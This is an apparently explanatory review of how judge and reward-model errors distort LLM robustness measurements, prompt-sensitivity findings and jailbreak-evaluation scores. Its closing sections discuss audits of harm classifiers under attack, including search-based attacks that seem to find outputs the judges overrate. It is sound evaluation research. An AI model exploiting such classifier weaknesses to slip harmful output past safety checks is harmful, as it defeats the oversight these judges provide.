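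Translation also changes more than surface form, because in the examples the response is in Chinese while the question stays in English. Translating both responses shouldn't reverse their order, but it could reasonably shrink the preferred response's lead. The typo results are more reliable, because randomly changing a few characters of the prompt can't correct or introduce a mistake in a response.

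### Confidence and training results

Zang and colleagues also tested whether losses of confidence predict problems when a reward model trains a language model. They chose five reward models with low risk in the chat audit and five with high risk, as measured by effect sizes. With each reward model, they used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same Llama-3-8B model, one on clean prompts and the other on perturbed prompts, whose added instructions led it to restyle its responses.

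GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers on 100 prompts. It was told to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, formatting and language. Because the same reward model trained both copies, differences in overall quality between reward models should affect the result less.

The higher a reward model's risk, the less often its perturbed copy won. The Spearman correlation was −0.881, where −1 means that one ranking exactly reverses the other. When Zang and colleagues used the change in ranking accuracy instead of risk, the correlation was only −0.261 (p = 0.467), so they found no clear relationship.

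Ten reward models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.97 to −0.56 for risk and −0.77 to 0.44 for the change in accuracy, and the two intervals overlap.

Choosing reward models from the two extremes also inflates the first correlation. If all five high-risk models had done worse than all five low-risk ones, and the order within each group had been random, the correlation would still have averaged −0.76. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the two groups differ, and weaker evidence about whether risk predicts small differences between ordinary reward models. The selection also biases the comparison against ranking accuracy, because it guarantees a wide spread of risk but not of changes in accuracy.

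The published changes in accuracy look unreliable too. Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt supposedly changed the accuracy of SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct on the chat questions by 57 percentage points. Wu and colleagues spaced out the punctuation in both the prompts and the responses, and found an average fall of about 1 point for other judges. Nine of the ten figures for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are identical to those for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, probably because of a copying error. If the correlation of −0.261 relies on figures like these, it is weak evidence against using changes in accuracy.

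It also doesn't contradict Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness, since they studied accuracy and not how much it changes under perturbation.

GPT-4o's role as the judge is another source of doubt, because a prompt to ignore style doesn't guarantee that style won't affect its judgments. If training with high-risk reward models under perturbation produces language models with odder formatting or more foreign-language answers, and GPT-4o rates such answers lower, the same correlation could appear even if the content is equally good. With 100 comparisons, each win rate also has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Human ratings of even some of the answers would make the result more convincing.

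Some separate evidence suggests that stability helps in training. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, and outputs produced using it won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs produced using a standard one.

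## How judge errors create, hide or reverse a robustness gap

Many robustness tests reduce the judge's output to pass or fail. The experimenter either asks a language model to mark each answer correct or incorrect, or sets a pass mark for a reward model's scores, and then compares the pass rates for clean and perturbed prompts. A pass rate of zero means that no answers passed, whereas the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. To work out how the judge's mistakes distort a pass rate, it is enough to know how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

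### Errors that stay constant

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. If θ is the true pass rate, then

observed pass rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Suppose a tested model gives good answers to 80% of clean prompts and 70% of perturbed ones, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. Out of 100 answers to clean prompts, the judge passes 72 of the 80 good ones and 4 of the 20 bad ones, or 76 in total. Out of 100 answers to perturbed prompts, it passes 63 of the 70 good ones and 6 of the 30 bad ones, or 69 in total. The true gap is 0.10, but the observed gap is 0.07.

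The same thing happens with any numbers, as long as both error rates are the same in the two conditions. Write θc and θp for the true pass rates with clean and perturbed prompts. Then

observed gap = [TPR × θc + FPR × (1 − θc)] − [TPR × θp + FPR × (1 − θp)]
= (TPR − FPR) × (θc − θp).

The factor TPR − FPR (Youden's J) is 0.7 here. For any imperfect judge that passes good answers more often than bad ones, J is between 0 and 1, so the measured gap is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. If J is 0, the measured gap is zero, and if J is negative, the measured gap is reversed.

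Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the observed pass rate is too high when the true pass rate θ is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when θ is above it. In the example this threshold is 0.67 and both true pass rates are above it, so the judge slightly underestimates both.

Constant errors can still hide a gap in a small test. Assuming the two sets of answers are independent, a test with 100 prompts would show a gap with the wrong sign about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for a perfect judge. Using more prompts solves this problem.

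### When the perturbation changes the judge

The judge may also receive the perturbed prompt, and this may change its error rates. The clean pass rate in the table is always 0.76.

| Effect of the perturbation | True gap | TPR, perturbed | FPR, perturbed | Observed pass rate, perturbed | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unchanged | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Judge rejects more good answers | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
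| Judge passes more bad answers | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| Judge rejects more good answers, tested model unaffected | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The judge can therefore double the gap, reverse it or produce one from nothing. An FPR of about 0.43 would hide the gap exactly. In general,

observed gap = J × (θc − θp) + (fall in TPR) × θp − (rise in FPR) × (1 − θp),

where J is the judge's value on clean prompts. A change in TPR counts in proportion to the good answers, and a change in FPR in proportion to the bad ones. For a strong tested model that gives good answers to 95% of the prompts in both conditions, a 5-point fall in TPR creates a gap of almost 5 points, while even a 30-point rise in FPR moves the result by only 1.5. With today's best models, false fragility is therefore a bigger danger than hidden damage, at least on tasks they find easy.

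A simple model of guessing suggests when each error will occur. *Judging the Judges* (2024) assumes that a judge applies the grading criteria correctly to some answers and passes the rest with a fixed probability, whether or not they are correct. If k is the share it grades properly and g is the probability that it passes one of the others, then

observed pass rate = k × θ + (1 − k) × g.

In this model, k equals J and g equals the threshold of Lee and colleagues, so the judge in the example has k = 0.7 and g = 0.67. If garbled prompts make the judge guess more often, the observed pass rate moves towards g. If k falls to 0.5, a perfectly robust model with a true pass rate of 95% appears to lose 6 points, while an equally robust model with a true pass rate of 40% appears to gain 5.

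A judge's error rate can also change when the judge stays the same. Suppose a reward model's scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and every answer is acceptable. If the quality of answers to clean prompts is 2 points above the pass mark, the judge passes 98% of them. If the perturbation lowers their quality to 1 point above the mark, it passes only 84%. The observed gap of 14 percentage points reflects a real decline in quality, but the share of acceptable answers hasn't changed.

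### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have studied these errors for decades, because they often compare how common a disease is in two groups when some diagnoses are wrong. They call errors *non-differential* if they occur at the same rates in both groups and *differential* if the rates differ. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), explains that non-differential errors in the outcome generally bias a result towards no effect, though chance can push a single study the other way. Differential errors can bias it in either direction. For example, women who work night shifts may attend breast cancer screening less often, so doctors may miss more of their cancers.

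Clinical trials are a closer parallel to a robustness test because they compare a yes-or-no outcome under two conditions. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes trials that classify each patient as responding to treatment or not. If classification errors are equally common in both arms, the treatment looks less effective than it is.

Even a small difference in error rates can matter. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated tests that detected 97.5% of infections in one group and 92.5% in the other, with no false positives. The estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high when detection was better among vaccinated people, and 4% too low when it was better among unvaccinated people.

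*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* applies the distinction to data from Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who linked deaths after childbirth to particles from autopsies. Mortality in his data differed by 8.0 percentage points between two periods, but he counted all deaths, including some from other causes. Correcting for this changed the difference markedly only if the error rate varied between the periods. Depending on the assumptions, the corrected figure ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0.

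### Comparisons between tested models

Robustness studies often compare models to find which is more fragile. If the judge has the same error rates for every model and condition, it shrinks all the gaps by the same factor and keeps their order. If its error rates differ between models, the order can change even when the perturbation doesn't affect those rates. Suppose the true gap is 0.10 for model A and 0.08 for model B. If J, the factor by which judge errors scale the gap, is 0.5 for A's answers and 0.8 for B's, the observed gaps are 0.050 and 0.064, so A looks more robust than B although it is more fragile.

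Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The gaps below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Judged gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
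| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 |

In biology, both judges reversed the true result, and in mathematics they found a difference where there was practically none. All four 95% intervals for the judged gap exclude zero, and the judges agreed, so neither the usual statistics nor a comparison of the judges revealed the errors. Favouritism towards a judge's own model family can't explain the biology result, because Gemma 4 underrated the older Gemma model.

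The second row also shows that a judge can have the same J for two models and still bias the comparison between them. If the judge is 4 points more lenient towards one model, on good and bad answers alike, J is the same for both models but the favoured model's pass rate is inflated by 4 points.

Writing style may cause some of these differences. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gave judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Judges were more accurate the more the model that wrote the correct solution outperformed the other model overall. The paper suggests that stronger models write more convincingly, which would also help their wrong answers pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found on three programming benchmarks that the FPR rises with the tested model's ability. With an FPR of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the true gap of 0.10 in the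 running example would appear as 0.05, so a stronger model could look more robust only because the judge misses more of its failures.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, on questions with two options, a judge weaker than the tested models can even reverse their whole ranking. Suppose the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80% of the questions. Two tested models also answer all of those questions correctly, and their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. On the remaining 20%, the judge marks every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so the weaker model scores 95% and the stronger one 85%. Similarly, if a perturbation lowered one model's true accuracy from 95% to 85% by making it fail only on questions that the judge also gets wrong, its measured score would rise by 10 points.

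### Selecting from many answers

Some systems generate N answers and submit one that the judge likes, which gives false positives more chances to get through. If the system picks at random among the answers that pass, Iyengar's formula for the chance that it submits a good one is

(TPR × θ / p) × (1 − (1 − p)^N),

where p is the observed pass rate for single answers. As N grows, the chance approaches TPR × θ / p, the share of passing answers that are really good. In the running example this limit is 95% for clean prompts. For perturbed prompts it is 91% if the judge doesn't change and 81% if its FPR rises to 0.5.

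If the judge that selects the answers also measures the result, the observed gap disappears. With ten answers per prompt, at least one almost always passes, so the observed pass rate is close to 100% in both conditions. In the case where the false positive rate rises, the true gap is about 14 points, larger than without selection.

These figures assume that all prompts are equally difficult. Selection does more harm on prompts that the tested model can never answer correctly, because every answer that passes is a false positive. With an FPR of 0.2, a single wrong answer passes 20% of the time, but at least one of ten independent wrong answers passes 89% of the time. Such prompts can be common, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 mathematics problems that Iyengar examined.

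Adding judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language model judges.

In best-of-N selection with a reward model, success when N is large depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are good. If a perturbation leads the reward model to give a few bad answers extremely high scores, the system will tend to submit them, even if the average score hardly changes.

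In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled programs until one passed the basic tests of a coding benchmark, then checked it with a much more thorough set. Programs from weaker models that passed the basic tests failed the thorough ones more often, partly because weaker models write more bad programs to begin with. With the error rates of the running example, 5% of passing answers are bad if the true pass rate is 80%, but 34% are bad if it is 30%. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would not have seen the problem if they had used the basic tests both to select programs and to grade them.

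Selection can also make a robust model look fragile. Some tests try many rewordings of a prompt and count the model as robust only if it passes on all of them. If a model answers ten rewordings correctly and the judge has a TPR of 0.9, the model passes all ten only 35% of the time, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

### Why high agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting its agreement with humans, meaning the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. In the running example, agreement on clean prompts is 88% in every row of the table, whether the observed gap is 0.14 or −0.02. Including perturbed prompts in the check hardly helps if the experimenter pools the two conditions. Agreement is then 84% when the judge's errors double the gap and 83% when they reverse it. Overall agreement doesn't distinguish false positives from false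 negatives, which have opposite effects on the gap.

Dorner and colleagues show that if agreement is r, the judge's pass rate can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two pass rates can be wrong in opposite directions, so the judge is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if the true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 24 points at 88% agreement. Guaranteeing the sign of a 10-point gap would require agreement above 95% in both conditions.

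This is a worst case, and real errors usually cancel to some extent. *GAUGE* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between judges' rankings of customer-service agents and the agents' verifiable pass rates. But when two agents' pass rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the worse agent about 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%). The choice of judge matters more for some tasks than others. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges split their first-place rankings among three models on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, while four of the five produced identical rankings on a second benchmark, MindEval.

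*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites evidence from text ranking that judges disagree mostly about pairs of similar quality, which limits the effect on overall rankings. This is less reassuring for a robustness test, because the answers to clean and perturbed prompts are often of similar quality. The paper also found that judges tend to disagree with humans on the same items, and that a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge.

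The human labels can mislead too. Researchers often combine several raters' verdicts into one label per answer, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that this can make a judge appear to match or surpass humans when the raters disagree. If perturbed prompts are harder for people to interpret, raters may disagree more about the answers to them, and agreement between the judge and the human labels will be least informative on those prompts, where the judge most needs checking.

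## Whether prompt sensitivity is produced by the scoring method

Many papers report that language models do noticeably better or worse when researchers reword the prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring rules and disappears when a language model grades the answers.

They are probably right about the scoring rules they tested. But their results don't show that models answer a question equally well however users word it, because a model's average accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change.

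### The argument and the experiment

The argument is that different prompts lead a model to phrase the same answer differently. A rigid rule recognises some of these phrasings and misses others, so the measured accuracy changes even if the model's choice does not. In the error model of the previous section, the rule's true positive rate depends on the prompt. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions with either of two prompts, and the rule recognises 98% of its right answers with the first prompt and 70% with the second. Its measured accuracy will be 88% with the first and 63% with the second.

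Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four of the models are open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested reply format.

The rigid rule for multiple-choice questions was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. For NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the rule counted the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half credit if the reference is "50 years". The alternative was to give Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and have it judge whether the reply matched the reference.

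The largest difference was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

The model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings that different templates produce, with the same models in both columns.

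| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scoring | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper also gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the judge on the first three benchmarks, but these include the three proprietary models, which the log-likelihood figures leave out. On ARC-Challenge, the proprietary models score 94–96% and the open ones 83–90%, so including the proprietary models makes the ranking look more stable. Among the four open models, rankings on GPQA Diamond still changed a lot from one template to another.

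MATH also supports the argument. Its rule-based scorer simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent forms, and scores from both this scorer and the judge hardly vary across templates. The problem is therefore badly designed rules rather than rule-based scoring in general. However, the MATH templates are also very similar. They mostly swap headings such as "Problem" and "Task", and four of the 12 repeat the wording of others and differ only in their worked examples.

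### What log-likelihood scoring measures

Log-likelihood scoring measures which option a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. The model writes no reply, so there is none to misread, but this is a different behaviour from choosing an option in a written reply. One of the templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability of "B" immediately after the prompt is weak evidence of which option it would choose.

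Gemma-2's lowest accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing among four options would give. Under at least one template, the score apparently reflected little of the model's ability to answer the questions.

The same problem can make a model look more robust than it is. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks and scored 34 models by their most probable next token. Accuracy fell, but rankings stayed fairly stable. Six of the models, from several developers, have almost identical accuracies: 22% on ARC-Challenge, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenbookQA. Most likely, the scorer recorded the same option for every question. If so, paraphrasing cannot change their scores, and they will stay at the bottom of the ranking.

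One of the six is an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a model of the same name and size on MMLU. It scored 30.2% when they took its answers from first-token probabilities and 50.8% when they took them from its written responses. The model usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token was not the option it chose. The two methods gave different answers for 57% of the questions.

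Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the instability remains when the scorer reads the model's written answer. They made four misspelled versions of each question and calculated the entropy of the model's four answers, which is 0 bits if all four agree and 0.81 if one differs. For Gemma, the average was 0.60 bits with first-token scoring and 0.40 with written answers. An average of 0.40 would result if one of the four answers differed on about half of the questions.

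Scoring the written answer instead of the first token reduced the entropy by a similar proportion for two Llama 2 models. It did not reduce the entropy for a Mistral model, whose first token usually matched its written answer. In this test, the scoring method explains only part of the models' sensitivity to typos, though these models are small and old.

Whether the rest of the log-likelihood variation is an artifact depends on how people use the model. *My Answer is C* (2024) recommends inspecting written answers because they are closer to real use, and for chatbots they are. But some software classifies or ranks texts by reading a model's probabilities directly, so the variation affects its results.

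### A judge with the answer key

The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had a fairly easy task, because it only had to decide whether a reply matched the reference answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On NarrativeQA, where answers are free text, kappa was only 0.67. A reward model in a test like TREvaL must assess quality without a reference answer, so these results are weak evidence that it would be equally stable.

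The design does avoid one of TREvaL's weaknesses. The judge always received the original question, whichever template the tested model received, so a change of template could affect the judge only through the reply.

Even so, the judge may have created some variation. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge grading with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the standard deviations were similar for six of the seven models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.005 with the GPT judge and 0.020 when Gemini graded itself. Its average accuracy was also 0.8 points lower when it graded itself. If both judges graded the same replies, these differences must come from the judges. A single template on which Gemini wrongly rejected 7% to 9% of its own replies could explain them.

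A more important limitation is that the templates change only the text around the question. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, they just add a sentence such as "Let your knowledge shine". None introduces typos or rewords the question, so the experiment provides little evidence about those perturbations.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

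| Tested model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Six open models (range) | 7.1 to 9.4 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

These figures overstate the typical effect because they reflect only the worst change in each group. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2 points. Romanou and colleagues asked the models to output the letter of their answer, so some of the fall could still be scoring error if garbled questions led to replies without a clear letter. When Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss under three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models are about a year old, and their successors may lose fewer points.

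### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues had three students grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 replies were right or all 12 were wrong. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but for the other 27% of the questions, at least one template changed the outcome.

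Grading errors could explain some of these cases. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a set of 12 has an 11% chance of containing at least one error. But the error rate would have to be above 5% to explain all the mixed results on GPQA Diamond, where each label is the majority verdict of three people.

A small standard deviation is compatible with this much instability. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model's answers to 14% of them are right or wrong at random, with equal probability, each time the template changes. The standard deviation of its accuracy is then

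√(0.14 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.006.

This is close to Gemma-2's standard deviation of 0.005 on ARC-Challenge, where 14% of its sampled questions had mixed results. Adding questions would lower the standard deviation further without making any answer more stable.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they paraphrased the questions themselves. They gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions without answer options and used deterministic decoding to limit random variation. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, but the model's answers received conflicting labels in up to 47% of the paraphrase sets.

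On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy was only 0.5 points higher when each question was scored by the most common result across all wordings instead of the result on the original wording, even though the result changed for 16.5% of the questions. Faulty paraphrases probably account for some of these changes, since human annotators agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in only 92–98% of the pairs they checked.

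In the paper's largest figures, a change of result isn't always a change between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's result changed for 21.8% of the questions, but it answered only 9.1% correctly in their original wording and 6.8% when judged by the most common result. So at most 15.9% of the questions can have changed to or from "correct", and the remaining changes must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt.

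*Brittlebench* provides a way to separate stable from unstable answers. If qᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, then

total variance = variance of qᵢ across questions + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty for this model, and the second measures how often the model's success on the same question changes. If a model with 50% accuracy always answers half of the questions correctly and always fails on the rest, all its variance, 0.25, is in the first term. If another model has the same accuracy because it gets every question right half the time, all its variance is in the second term.

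The second term made up about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so this term also includes any random variation between runs and is an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. These figures are shares of each model's total variance, which is small when accuracy is high. For a model with 95% accuracy, the total is only 0.0475, and a quarter of that is the variance that would result if the model had a 50% chance of success on about 5% of questions and its results on the rest never changed.

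Average reward scores can hide the same instability. If a perturbation improves as many answers as it damages, by equal amounts, the drop rate in a test like TREvaL will be zero.

### How judges respond to their own instructions

Replacing a rigid rule with a language model also means choosing how to word the judge's instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether the wording matters, using 25 judges from eight developers and 880 items that people had already labelled. In one pair of prompts, the statement to be judged stays the same, but the instruction changes from "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" to "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO".

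A judge can also give different verdicts on identical prompts, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each judge twice with each instruction. They subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between the two wordings. The table shows the difference as extra disagreement and omits cases where a judge's verdicts matched on less than 90% of the repeats.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Extra disagreement from rewording |
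|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judge whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge's ratings more ways to differ. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low reduced the extra disagreement to 7.4 points. Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose that threshold for a meaningful effect after seeing the first results.

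Rewording affected some judges much more than others. On factual accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 10.0 points and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6. The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions require the same judgment.

The measure can make a noisy judge look stable. If a judge answers "yes" to an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the paper's formula for extra disagreement reduces to (p − q)². A judge with no randomness that reverses its verdict on 4% of items scores 4 points. A judge whose probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% on every item also scores 4 points, even though its share of "yes" verdicts falls by 20 points.

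Something similar may have happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in an agent framework instead of calling it directly. On factual accuracy, the model's agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports larger effects, but from a very small sample. It gave two GPT models two equivalent prompts for choosing the better of two responses and took the majority of 20 verdicts per prompt. The two prompts produced the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions for one model and 7 of 10 for the other. Agreement on 7 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. Some of the disagreement may be random, because the experiment did not measure how often the majority verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so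 more than the wording changed.

None of this directly contradicts Hua and colleagues, who kept the judge's instructions the same for all templates of a benchmark and supplied a reference answer, which the judges in *JudgeSense* did not have. When a robustness test uses fixed instructions, the wording of those instructions cannot by itself create a gap between clean and perturbed prompts, but it can change the size of a gap by making the judge stricter or more lenient. *JudgeSense* cannot show how large this effect would be, because its measure does not capture whether verdicts are correct, and reversals in opposite directions could cancel out in a judge's average, just as they do in a tested model's accuracy.

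## Judge errors in tests of safety under attack

Safety researchers test language models by sending them harmful requests, often disguised so that the model is less likely to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge decides the model gave a harmful answer. An attack looks stronger and the tested model less safe if the judge marks harmless answers as harmful, and the attack looks weaker if the judge misses harmful ones.

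The judge usually reads the original request, not the disguised one, which removes one source of error in tests like TREvaL. But attacks also change the tested model's answers, and a judge that works well on ordinary answers may work badly on these.

### An audit of flagged outputs

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and concluded that the judges do only slightly better than chance. They put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from plain requests to automated attacks.

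A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored every output for harmfulness from 0 to 1. People then labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5, because nearly all the others were refusals or irrelevant text. The labels run from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counts as harmful. The labels reflect whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would not work still count.

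Schwinn and colleagues used these labels to test four other judges: HarmBench's own classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They balanced the harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, which left 2,746 outputs and meant that guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

Accuracy depended on the tested model, the attack and the topic. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the largest Gemma model. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall, and some individual requests were much harder than others. With about 137 outputs per combination, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain part of the gap between 45% and 58%.

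Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an output harmful would not help much. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), depending on the attack. The lowest figure came from an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, and the highest from one that does not. This is consistent with the search finding outputs that judges overrate, but it is a single comparison, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.05.

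Combining judges did not help much. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. When Schwinn and colleagues selected outputs that all the other judges had misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy fell, for example to 17% or 30%. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed near its usual level.

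One possible remedy is to test only with requests that judges handle well. Schwinn and colleagues kept the 41 of the 100 requests that were judged most accurately, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. But they chose those 41 using the same labels they used to measure the improvement, with about 27 outputs per request, so some of the gain is probably luck. Removing the requests that are hard to judge also leaves the kinds of harm they represent largely untested.

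### Which percentage is harmful

The paper lists 1,437 of its 6,642 outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages are almost certainly swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. If so, the two harmless scores must cover at least 40% of the sample, which is inconsistent with 22%.

People judged about 78% of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful to be not harmful. A stricter human standard for harm is unlikely to explain this, because the labelling rules count even partial compliance with disclaimers as harmful. A check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful, so labelling mistakes can't explain it either, unless they were far more common than that check suggests.

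Even a good judge can produce such a low figure when few outputs are harmful. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If half of 10,000 outputs are harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful and 150 harmless outputs, so 97% of its flags are right. If only 100 are harmful, it flags 90 harmful and 297 harmless outputs, so only 23% of its flags are right. One of the attacks in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most attempts fail, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

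### What "near chance" describes

The 57% accuracy covers only outputs that StrongREJECT scored as harmful, so it doesn't estimate how often these judges are right about all outputs under attack. The audit excludes the clear refusals that any judge would get right. The harmless outputs that remain are ones StrongREJECT misjudged, and other judges are likely to misjudge them too.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. One judge flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A second judge flags 85 of those 90 harmful outputs, 72 of those 90 harmless ones and nothing else.

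| Outputs used to test the second judge | Number | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 913 | 91% |
| Only those the first judge flagged | 180 | 103 | 57% |

The same judge is very accurate on one set and close to chance on the other. The audit also can't include the 10 harmful outputs that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled them.

Evidence from unfiltered data is much more favourable to the judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on 400 outputs from four models and five attacks, with refusals included. HarmBench's classifier, which Schwinn and colleagues also tested, agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of the outputs. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5%, and JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions, on 92.3%. JADES may have had an advantage because the dataset comes from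 the paper that introduced it.

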